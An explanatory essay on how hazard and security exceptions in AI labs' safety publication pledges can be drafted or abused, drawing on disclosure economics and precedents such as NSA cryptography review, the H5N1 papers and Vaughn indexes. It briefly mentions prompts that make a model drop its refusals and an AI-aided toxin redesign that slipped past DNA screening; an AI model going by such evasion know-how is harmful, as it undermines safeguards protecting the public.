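# Security and hazard exceptions in AI safety publication pledges

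## What publication pledges promise and what they except

A publication pledge is an organisation's public promise to publish or share its safety research or findings. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have made such promises since at least 2018, when OpenAI adopted its Charter. Safety research here means work on preventing serious harm from AI, whether the harm comes from misuse or from a system behaving in ways its makers did not intend.

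Most pledges include a written or implied exception that lets the organisation withhold some material. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen AI companies agreed to in May 2024, contain a typical one. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. In those cases, they should still give fuller detail to "trusted actors" such as governments, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some findings are dangerous to publish, so a pledge with no exception would be reckless, but a company could interpret an exception so broadly that little of the promise remained.

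### Why outsiders want the research

Several companies train models of roughly similar power. If one of them finds a better way to stop a model from helping a poisoner, only its own model becomes safer until rivals learn the method. Secrecy also wastes effort, because a team can spend months on an experiment that another team has already found to be a dead end. Governments can also use the findings. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, argue that published results give outsiders time to prepare safeguards and evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little.

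In most of machine learning, authors must disclose more when the stakes of a result are higher, so that others can rerun it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal addressed to a leading conference in the field, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the reverse is true of frontier safety. An ordinary image-recognition result comes with its code, the trained model and a fixed test set, while a company's statement that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons tends to come as prose, without the test protocol. McCaslin and colleagues give an older warning from medicine, where by their account the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

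*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further, calling on researchers to preregister their protocols and release data, models and test code from the outset. It argues that opacity is itself a hazard in safety-critical work, and that standards such as DO-178C, which governs aircraft software, already require evidence that reviewers can inspect in full. But makers of aircraft software show that evidence to a certifying authority, and the public does not normally see it, so the precedent supports outside review more strongly than it supports publication.

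### What a pledge may cover

A promise to "share safety research" can refer to three quite different kinds of document.

Research papers report general findings, such as a training method or a way to monitor a model for deception, and their main readers are researchers who might apply these findings to a different system.

Each safety report, which developers call a model card or system card, covers one model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes these reports as public documentation of the safety testing behind a newly deployed model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's promise to disclose the scope of testing, the results for each category of risk the company tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. OpenAI adds that such disclosures may be "redacted or summarized where necessary, such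 as to protect intellectual property or safety."

A company's safety rules, usually called a frontier safety framework, set out how it plans to manage risk as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks often include the promise to publish model reports, so a company that rewrites its framework may also change what it has promised to disclose in later reports.

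A pledge to publish one kind of document does not cover other kinds. A laboratory can issue a long report on every model and keep the research behind its safeguards private without breaking a promise, unless it also pledged to publish that research.

### Three grounds for withholding

A ground is the reason that an exception accepts for holding something back. Three of them concern safety.

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gives the usual definition of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. For example, an AI laboratory might test its model by asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous and receive a good answer. Publishing that answer to show how the test works would give readers the instructions.

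Bostrom divided such hazards by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea. For example, knowing that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be enough for a capable team to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because an attacker faces a huge number of possible methods and benefits from learning which ones worry the experts. This weakens the common reply that a finding is harmless because anyone could look it up. It also complicates secrecy, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden information is worth having.

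Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards is broader than what AI companies mean by the term. It includes the risk that a rival firm learns a company's methods and weakens its market position, so by his definition an ordinary trade secret also guards against an information hazard. Pledges usually list commercial secrecy separately, as the Seoul commitments do, which makes sense because the harm falls on the company, not the public. Bostrom thought the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, and he warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

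The security exception covers information that would help someone break into, steal or bypass a particular system, such as a prompt that reliably makes a named model drop its refusals. It overlaps heavily with the information hazard exception, but a security risk, unlike the danger from a toxin recipe, is limited to one system and normally ends when the developer fixes the fault.

Capability spillover happens when safety research makes AI systems more powerful in general, for the laboratory that did it or for its rivals. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF largely to make models do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. People dispute how much it sped up the field. One commenter on Paul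 Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that ChatGPT alone had an effect equal to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Others in the discussion thought RLHF deserved little of the credit, because a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have done about as well.

Spillover can happen without a malicious reader, because any competent laboratory that picks up the method moves faster. Withholding the paper keeps the method from rivals, but the laboratory that invented it can still use it to speed up. Anyone who cites spillover as a reason to withhold therefore has to believe that it is worse for several companies to speed up than for one to do so, which is a claim about competition as much as about safety.

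One piece of safety research can raise more than one of these worries. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals people give them could also increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. It recommends that technical papers on such techniques routinely include a short assessment of whether the method would help irresponsible or malicious users.

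### Why some results are hard to publish

The case for withholding is most concrete in biology. To learn whether an AI system would help someone make a biological weapon, researchers would ideally run an uplift study, which compares participants who attempt a task with the AI system to others who have only the internet. Bengio and colleagues explain that conducting such a study on real weapons work, or publishing its results, risks breaking national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often substitute harmless tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, and reason from those to the dangerous ones. Much of the other relevant data is classified, particularly data on how states use AI.

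To convince a sceptic that a study found a large effect, its authors would have to say which model they used, how they questioned it and at which steps it helped. An attacker would want the same details, so making the study more convincing also makes it more useful to an attacker. The authors can publish withheld details later, but they cannot take back what they have published.

Some evidence supports this worry. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at finding faults in virology laboratory procedures. That year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude that the models would help novices build weapons. The evidence on how much models actually help is more mixed. Early studies found small effects or none, and a later one found substantial help on substitute tasks.

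Bengio and colleagues note that developers report biological and chemical test results in uneven detail, and sometimes withhold them entirely as too sensitive. They also find it unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger. Outside scientists are most likely to resolve this, but they cannot do so without seeing the results.

### Four ways to hold something back

A laboratory that withholds a whole result may leave outsiders unaware that the result exists. The other methods give the public more.

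McCaslin and colleagues show how to redact a document informatively, using an invented test question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the names and replace the procedure in the answer with a note that four steps, about 600 words, are missing. Readers can't follow the procedure, but they can tell how much was removed and roughly how demanding the question was.

A delay withholds all or part of a document for a time. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, advises keeping specific weaknesses in a model private until the developer has fixed them, or for a preset period such as twelve months.

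Private sharing limits the material to selected people. Several developers already give national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, many details that they leave out of their public reports. The Frontier Model Forum reserves a middle tier for trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers, who may see full descriptions of a threat and detailed test methods. McCaslin and colleagues want the independent party that has seen the missing details to supply a statement for the public report.

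How much a company can fairly claim should depend on the method it chose. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors who show their evidence to reviewers in confidence may still make strong claims, with qualifications. They would let authors who can't show it to anyone mention the finding, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

### Five questions to ask of an exception

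Exceptions that sound alike can work very differently, and five questions bring out most of the differences.

1. Which grounds does the clause accept? OpenAI's wording on model reports names intellectual property beside safety, and the words "such as" leave room for other reasons.

2. How much harm must be in prospect? Under the Seoul wording the harm has to be out of proportion to the benefit for society, so a doubtful case should go to publication. The Frontier Model Forum starts from the opposite side and advises wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it creates no hazard.

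3. Who decides? The decider may be the researcher, a manager, a journal editor or an outside committee. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a confidential panel overrule authors who ask for more secrecy than their material needs.

4. Does anyone give notice? Notice is a public statement that something has been withheld, with or without the reason. Bostrom's attention hazard is the main argument against it, though a notice can usually name a ground without describing the content.

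5. Does the withholding expire? Security secrets have a natural end in the repair of the fault. Hazardous knowledge may have none, and then only a fixed date or a scheduled review will reopen the question.

Researchers at Microsoft had both a reason to withhold their work and a condition for releasing it. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the altered sequences to four companies that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests. Nearly all of the sequences passed, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. The team treated the work as an information hazard, since a full account would have taught readers how to evade the screening, and kept it confidential until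 the screening companies had patched their software.

The journal *Science* rejected the first manuscript because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement that followed. The data and code are sorted into tiers by degree of hazard. Researchers who want the sensitive tiers apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, where an expert committee decides on each request. Microsoft has publicly disclosed that the restricted material exists and explained how to request it, and the terms allow declassification when the risk subsides.

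Two features of this case do not transfer easily to a laboratory's own pledge. An editor could refuse the paper until its authors found a way for others to check it, and Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the access scheme running. No editor reviews a safety report that a company posts on its own website, so any comparable check has to come from the wording of the pledge or from the law.

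## How an exception can empty a pledge

The wording of a pledge helps outsiders only if a company could break the pledge and they could see that it had. If a company says "We will publish a safety report within thirty days of releasing a model," anyone can check on the thirty-first day whether the report has appeared. But a company that says "We will share our safety research where appropriate" could publish nothing and still keep its word.

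Most pledges fall somewhere between these two, and where they fall depends as much on the exception as on the promise. Drafters can loosen an exception in small steps that each look reasonable.

### Taking a strict pledge apart

Suppose a laboratory promises to publish every safety result within six months of finishing it. It may withhold a result that contains instructions for making a biological weapon, but only if an outside expert agrees that it contains them. It will list every result it withholds and reconsider each one every year. The laboratory could break this promise by, for example, leaving a paper on deceptive models unpublished for a year, overruling the expert, omitting a withheld result from the list or skipping a review.

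If the grounds are open-ended, so that the laboratory may withhold results "for reasons such as safety or security", it can keep the paper on deceptive models private, since someone can always argue that the paper would help people who attack the model. The laboratory must still name a reason, and the expert can still reject an absurd one.

If the pledge then drops the expert and lets the laboratory withhold whatever it "believes" to be hazardous, an outsider who alleges a breach must prove that the laboratory did not hold that belief. A laboratory that is sincere but badly wrong has kept its promise, and the evidence that a laboratory was insincere is in its internal messages.

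A complaint is hard to win when the grounds for an exception are vague and the decision is made in private. If the developer also doesn't have to list what it withholds, outsiders won't know there is anything to complain about.

Without the yearly review, outsiders can't tell whether a company is delaying publication of a finding or never intends to publish it. Many safety findings concern a particular model, and a finding published after the company has retired that model comes too late for the people who used it.

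Finally, a laboratory can empty a pledge if it decides what counts as a safety result. Much research, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, could plausibly count as either safety or capability research. If the laboratory classifies an awkward result as capability research, the pledge no longer applies to it. The laboratory never has to invoke the exception, so safeguards on the exception would not catch that result, even if they included a narrow ground, an outside expert, a public list and a review date.

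After these five changes, the laboratory can publish nothing and still keep its pledge. Omitting the list of restrictions does more damage than leaving the grounds vague, because a complete list at least shows outsiders how often the laboratory relies on those grounds. Without a list, outsiders can't see this even if the grounds are narrow. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that without a decision procedure, an information hazard exception can become a cover for "selective opacity", and recommends, among other measures, a public entry for every restriction.

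### Two invented laboratories

Two hypothetical labs, A and B, have both promised to publish their safety research except where it is hazardous, and neither gives notice when it uses the exception. Lab A finishes 78 safety results in a year and withholds the 8 that are hazardous. Lab B finishes 100 and withholds 30, of which 10 are hazardous and 20 are only embarrassing to the company. One of those 20 might show that a safeguard the company advertises fails in long conversations.

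| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results finished | 78 | 100 |
| Hazardous, withheld | 8 | 10 |
| Merely awkward, withheld | 0 | 20 |
| Published | 70 | 70 |
| Share withheld | 10% | 30% |

Outsiders can see only the published results, and on those the two laboratories are equal. Lab B may even look safer, because it has left out its embarrassing results and Lab A has not.

A withholding log would show the difference between Lab A and Lab B. Such logs, already familiar from public records law, are public lists that give the ground for withholding each item but not its content. Lab A's log would list 8 of its 78 items, and Lab B's would list 30 of 100.

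The gap does not prove that Lab B has done anything wrong, since a laboratory that spent the year studying pathogens might honestly withhold 30 results in 100. To find out, someone has to read withheld items. Reading all 30 would take an outside auditor a long time and would expose hazardous material to one more person, but a small random sample reveals a lot. Suppose the auditor draws 3 of Lab B's 30 items. She misses the abuse only if all three come from the 10 that are truly hazardous, and the chance of that is

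10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28 = 720/24,360 ≈ 0.03.

She therefore has a 97% chance of finding at least one unjustified item.

The sample works this well because Lab B abuses the exception so freely. Suppose instead that a Lab C withholds 13 results, only 3 of them without justification. The chance of missing all three is now

10/13 × 9/12 × 8/11 = 720/1,716 ≈ 0.42,

which leaves a 58% chance of finding one, not much better than a coin toss. To push that chance above 90%, the auditor would have to read 7 of the 13 items. Random audits catch wholesale abuse cheaply, but to catch occasional abuse an auditor has to read a large part of what the laboratory withheld.

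The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises an unjustified item when she reads it. If she does so only half the time, her 97% chance against Lab B falls to about 71%. It also assumes that the log is complete and accurate. Lab B could leave its 20 awkward results off the log, or file them as capability research. Its log would then show 10 items out of 80, close to Lab A's rate, and an auditor who read every entry would find nothing wrong. To catch this, she would have to draw her sample from a record that the laboratory keeps for other reasons, such as its list of funded projects, and ask what happened to each project.

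*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also relies on chance, but to check published work. It proposes random spot checks and a lottery to pick which major safety claims an outside team must test, so that laboratories cannot steer the checkers toward their best results. It acknowledges that a well-funded organisation might still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

### When silence gives the secret away

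Logs and audits would be unnecessary if readers assumed the worst about anything a laboratory left out. Lab B would then gain nothing by hiding its 20 awkward results. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which that assumption is sound.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can state it for free, but he cannot lie about it. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller foresees this and states the true number. Economists call this unravelling.

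Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same for a salesman who holds several facts about his product and may conceal any of them. His proof assumes the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He mentioned the case where the buyer cannot check how many facts the salesman has, but did not explore it. Readers of a laboratory's research are in that position. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

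Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would not hurt the company's earnings. One answer is that outsiders may not know whether the manager has any news, which makes silence "indistinguishable from ignorance" (*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, 2026). *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds the same pattern across several later models, in which unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that he has none.

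Grossman's boxes of apples can illustrate how much this lets sellers hide. Suppose that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that buyers think there is an even chance that the seller never counted. Buyers will then value a silent seller's box at about 41 apples, and every seller who has counted 41 or fewer will keep quiet. If buyers think that only one seller in ten has not counted, sellers who have counted 23 or fewer will still keep quiet.

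Disclosure can also cost the sender something, and in Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model that cost is fixed. The higher it is, the better the news must be before a firm will disclose it (summarised in Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*). If proving the count costs a seller the value of ten apples, sellers with fewer than about 20 stay silent.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that these are versions of a single model. Let *x* be the value of what the firm knows, *c* the cost to the firm of disclosing it, and *P* the value that outsiders place on a silent firm. The firm stays silent when *x* − *c* is less than *P*. Outsiders who understand this set

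*P* = E(*x* | *x* < *P* + *c*),

which is the average value among firms that stay silent. If *c* is always zero, *P* would have to equal the average of values that all lie below it, which is impossible, so *P* sinks to the lowest value there is and everyone with anything better discloses. That is Grossman's result. A constant positive *c* gives Verrecchia's model. If *c* is sometimes zero and sometimes infinite, the model becomes Dye's, because a firm with nothing to report behaves like one that cannot afford to report it.

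A hazard exception fits the general version of the model, in which *c* varies and only the firm knows it. A laboratory may stay silent because a result is hazardous (high *c*) or because it is awkward (low *x*), and outsiders cannot tell which. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when values are very uncertain or costs are low, more uncertainty about the cost makes disclosure rarer. An open-ended ground for withholding adds to that uncertainty, because readers cannot tell what kinds of cost the laboratory is counting.

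They also show that a cost of disclosure does not always keep firms silent, contrary to common belief. If silence might conceal an extremely bad outcome, outsiders value silent firms so low that firms with moderately bad news disclose it despite the cost. So readers who seriously feared that a laboratory was hiding a catastrophe might get it to disclose more than trusting readers would.

### How far the models fit laboratories

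Model reports resemble Grossman's boxes, because readers know that a company with a powerful new model has probably tested it for dangerous biological knowledge, and they notice when a report has no chapter on the subject. Research papers are closer to Dye's case, because outsiders don't know whether a team ever studied a given question. A withholding log makes research more like Grossman's boxes, because readers can see how many results exist.

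Silence is safer for laboratories than the simplest models imply, partly because outsiders can seldom check a safety claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no independent check of the central claim cited in any of ten alignment papers, though this was a small pilot study coded by one person. An audience may also have few ways to respond. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers who can choose among only a limited number of actions, which can let a sender withhold some information. For example, if a regulator can only allow or block a release, a laboratory whose evidence barely meets the standard gains nothing by showing how narrowly it did so.

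Laboratories also choose their own experiments. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models a sender who privately chooses what to investigate, then chooses what to reveal. A team that expects an unwelcome answer can decline to run the test, and a log of finished results would not show that decision.

Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes a laboratory game in which one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should stay silent. Over 45 rounds, with players switching roles at random, receivers kept guessing too high when senders were silent, and senders with low numbers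 kept quiet.

The experimenters then gave receivers more information. Receivers guessed better and senders reported more when the experimenters announced what fraction of senders had reported at each number, but nothing changed when they announced the average number held by senders who had reported. This suggests that withholding logs could help, but a log with only counts and grounds would give readers less information than the fractions gave receivers, because it would not show how unfavourable the hidden results were. An auditor's summary could supply some of that information.

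In the models, *c* falls on the firm, but if a laboratory publishes a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, the harm falls mostly on people outside the laboratory. A laboratory that considered only its own interests might therefore publish too many hazardous findings as well as too few embarrassing ones. An exception permits it to withhold hazardous findings, and a vague exception also lets it withhold embarrassing ones.

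### The case for broad discretion

Drafters have good reason to write loose clauses, because nobody can list future hazards in advance. The Microsoft team that redesigned ricin had found a way past the companies that screen DNA orders, and a clause limited to weapons instructions might not have covered that finding. Even *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which calls for strict rules, acknowledges that capable AI systems take an unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can reveal everything they might do. If a pledge allowed withholding only on a fixed list of grounds, a laboratory that found a new kind of hazard might have to either publish it or break the pledge.

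This is a strong argument against closed lists, but it does not apply to the other features of a pledge. A clause can accept any hazard as a ground and still require notice, an outsider's participation in the decision and a date for review. *Epistemic Norms* proposes a committee that includes an independent reviewer and normally an outside expert. For each restriction, its members would write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how large the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, how much the laboratory will still disclose, and when they will review the decision. If any answer is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. For most of Lab B's 20 awkward results, whatever their subject, the committee would be unable to say who could misuse them and how.

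Committee review of exceptions takes time, and each member is one more person who knows the hazard. Publicly logging withheld results can also do harm. If a laboratory has only one biology project, a single biology entry reveals a good deal, and it may draw some readers' attention to the danger, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Reporting only broad categories and yearly totals reveals less. Some results may be so dangerous that even their existence should stay private, and a laboratory could report those to a government body instead of the public.

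Defenders of discretion also point out that using it is not a sign of bad faith. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that a firm usually knows the consequences of disclosure better than outsiders do, which fits AI companies well. A laboratory may know that its next model will make a harmless-looking result dangerous but be unable to explain this without describing the model.

All of this may be true of Lab A, which used its exception eight times and was right each time. But silence hurts Lab A, because it cannot show that it differs from Lab B. The gap in knowledge between a laboratory and outsiders is a reason both to let the laboratory decide first and to have somebody check its decision. Even an honest researcher whose method has just failed may overrate the danger of publishing the failure. Binding rules can also benefit the party they bind. In the market that *Withholding Verifiable Information*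 analyses, a seller who could commit in advance to a disclosure rule would do at least as well as one who decides afterwards.

Strict rules may also discourage safety research. Jin and colleagues note a theory that sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Similarly, a laboratory that had to log every finished safety result might finish fewer. Lab B, with 100 results and a bad log, could still be doing more for safety than a cautious laboratory with 30 results and a clean log. The theory does not predict how large this effect would be. Logging projects begun and abandoned as well would make the effect easier to detect, but would also add paperwork.

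The last defence is that a pledge with no content for outsiders can still have some for employees. A researcher who wants to publish can quote even a vague pledge to a reluctant manager, and may win the argument without any outsider hearing of it. Staff also often know which results exist, so they can see conduct that the public cannot.

How much a publication pledge helps a researcher in a dispute with a manager depends on how its exception is worded, because the manager can quote the pledge too. If the exception covers whatever the company considers sensitive, the researcher cannot show that the manager has misread it, and the manager is likely to win by rank. A narrower exception would let the researcher argue that it does not apply, and a duty to record reasons would force the manager to state a hazard that colleagues could examine. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*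 would go further by having committee members sign each restriction by name. Anyone who thought a restriction was too broad or past its review date could call for a second decision by a committee in which at least half the members had taken no part in the first.

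## Before AI: earlier rules for withholding research and records

Outside reviewers, expert committees and logs of withheld items all predate AI companies' pledges. American cryptographers worked under voluntary outside review from 1981. Two teams of flu researchers were involved in a public dispute over redaction in 2011 and 2012. Since 1973, US courts have required government agencies to account, item by item, for the records they withhold.

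### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had a near monopoly on cryptography until university researchers began publishing on it in the mid-1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break the arms export law. The society went ahead with the symposium. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) records that some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers, so that the universities would back them if the government prosecuted. The government did not prosecute, and the NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

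George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, sought a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office invoked a 1951 law and forbade him to disclose the device, under penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests and newspaper coverage.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a better approach. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group had not sought security clearances for its members, and it rejected compulsory review partly because it could not tell how much secrecy the agency needed.

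It proposed instead that authors send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would choose which research areas to cover after consulting the technical societies. It would return each paper promptly, with its reasons for any changes "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors would not have to submit papers or accept the agency's changes, so they would make the final decision.

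The NSA objected to open cryptography research on national security grounds. It feared that such research would give foreign governments codes the agency could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, or expose American codes. These concerns had no obvious end date, since some American code machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War and the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

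Davida dissented, arguing that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that poor codes in banks and businesses endangered the country more than published papers did (Landau, *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, 1988).

The surviving counts of how often the NSA objected to papers agree fairly well, at between 4% and 6%. Wallerstein counts about 46 papers by 1982, with two objections, and says both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counts 35 papers by the same year, also with two objections. By 1984 the total had reached about 200. The NSA said it had challenged nine of them, and that authors had changed six and withdrawn three.

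By 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers under the scheme, but the NSA would no longer give exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". Journal readers could not tell whether a passage had been cut from a paper, or whether another paper had never been published.

Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the scheme a failure that its intended users had all but ignored. The submission counts seem to contradict this. Wallerstein estimated that the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions in under two years would be a sizeable share. But the counts cover only papers that authors chose to send, and authors who expected an objection had the most reason not to send theirs. The NSA also worried that it might miss a "blockbuster" paper.

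The scheme was also less voluntary than it looked. By Pierce's account, the agency had threatened to resort to restrictive laws if researchers did not cooperate. The National Science Foundation, which funded much of the work, made one cryptographer's grant conditional on his withholding any result that might need classification while officials reviewed it, for up to sixty days. The foundation let the NSA comment on grant applications, but in return it would not accept objections without reasons.

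### Classify it or leave it open

By then the dispute had spread beyond cryptography. In August 1982 government departments used the threat of export law to force more than a hundred papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego, even though the papers were unclassified.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, was meant to end this uncertainty for federally funded basic research. Under the directive, results would stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if security did require control, the government would use classification. Before awarding a grant, the funding agency had to consider whether the work should be classified, and it then had to review its grants periodically. A scientist would therefore usually know the terms before starting, and any restriction would require a formal decision by an official with legal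 authority to make it.

The directive still allowed restrictions under existing statutes, including the export laws behind the quarrel in San Diego. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that universities were relieved until a closer reading turned up this loophole. The White House directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also limits "fundamental research" to work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development. The rule therefore doesn't cover research that a company pays for and treats as its own property.

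### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises US health agencies, reviewed both that autumn.

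The board considered the results important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. But it feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus, so in December it advised the journals to omit some of them. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to publish the idea and withhold the data.

In February 2012, the authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

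NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the board's test for publication. The test favours unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk to public health, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper passed because none of the viruses it described seemed to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters concluded that the altered viruses did spread and seemed as deadly as the original strain. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had used milder strains.

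They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. It also worried that countries where the virus was circulating would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be censoring useful findings. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a fast-spreading strain in time, and that focusing too much on laboratory mutations might distract from those arising in nature.

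By the time the board reversed its position in March, both the papers and the evidence had changed. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka attributed the decision to a better understanding of what his work meant for public health. Outsiders cannot fully check this, since some of the evidence remains secret. The 12-to-6 vote also required Fouchier's paper to leave out anything that would allow someone to build a virus both highly deadly and airborne.

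The December advice also had a practical problem, because health officials and flu researchers needed the missing details and no system existed for sharing the details with them alone. In March the board was still calling for such a system. It described many of the obstacles as legal and urged the government to act quickly, and the minority agreed. The board did not cite the lack of a system as its reason for backing publication, but without one, any redaction would have kept the details from the people who could use them to protect the public. The arrangement Microsoft's ricin team made could work largely because an organisation was ready to take requests for the restricted data.

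The board could only advise, but the US health secretary accepted its recommendations in April, and both papers appeared within the next few months. The board published its votes and the arguments of both sides. It also complained that reviewers should look for such hazards early in a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready for a journal.

### The Vaughn index

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and lets the agency refuse on nine grounds, including national security, trade secrets and personal privacy. The agency initially decides whether to release its own records.

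Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The commission refused. When he sued, it told the court in general terms that exemptions covered the documents. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington held that this was not enough, because Vaughn could not argue about documents he had never seen and a judge would have had to review them all without his help. The court told the commission to divide the documents into parts, name the exemption claimed for each part and explain why it applied.

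Lawyers call the resulting list a Vaughn index. A typical entry might describe a four-page memorandum of 3 May from an agency's general counsel to its director, withheld as legal advice. This gives the requester enough information to challenge the claim without revealing the advice. The agency has to prove that the exemption applies. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the document in private. In Vaughn's case the commission had to defend its claims in detail, and in 1975 the same court rejected most of them.

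Agencies seldom prepare such an index until the requester sues, though. When a request covers thousands of records, courts also let agencies describe them by category, which makes it easier to hide a weak claim for withholding among strong ones.

Sometimes an agency keeps secret even whether a record exists. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to stop the press reporting on the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship used in an attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the appeals court did not forbid such an answer but required the agency to justify it publicly in as much detail as it could before the judge considered any secret explanation. The CIA later dropped this position and released some of the records.

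Agencies still use the reply, now known as a Glomar response, when confirming or denying that records exist would cause a harm that an exemption covers. To protect the secret, an agency also has to give this reply when it has no records. If it said "we have none" whenever that was true, people could infer from a refusal to answer that it had some. Giving the same reply in both cases prevents the unravelling that Grossman described.

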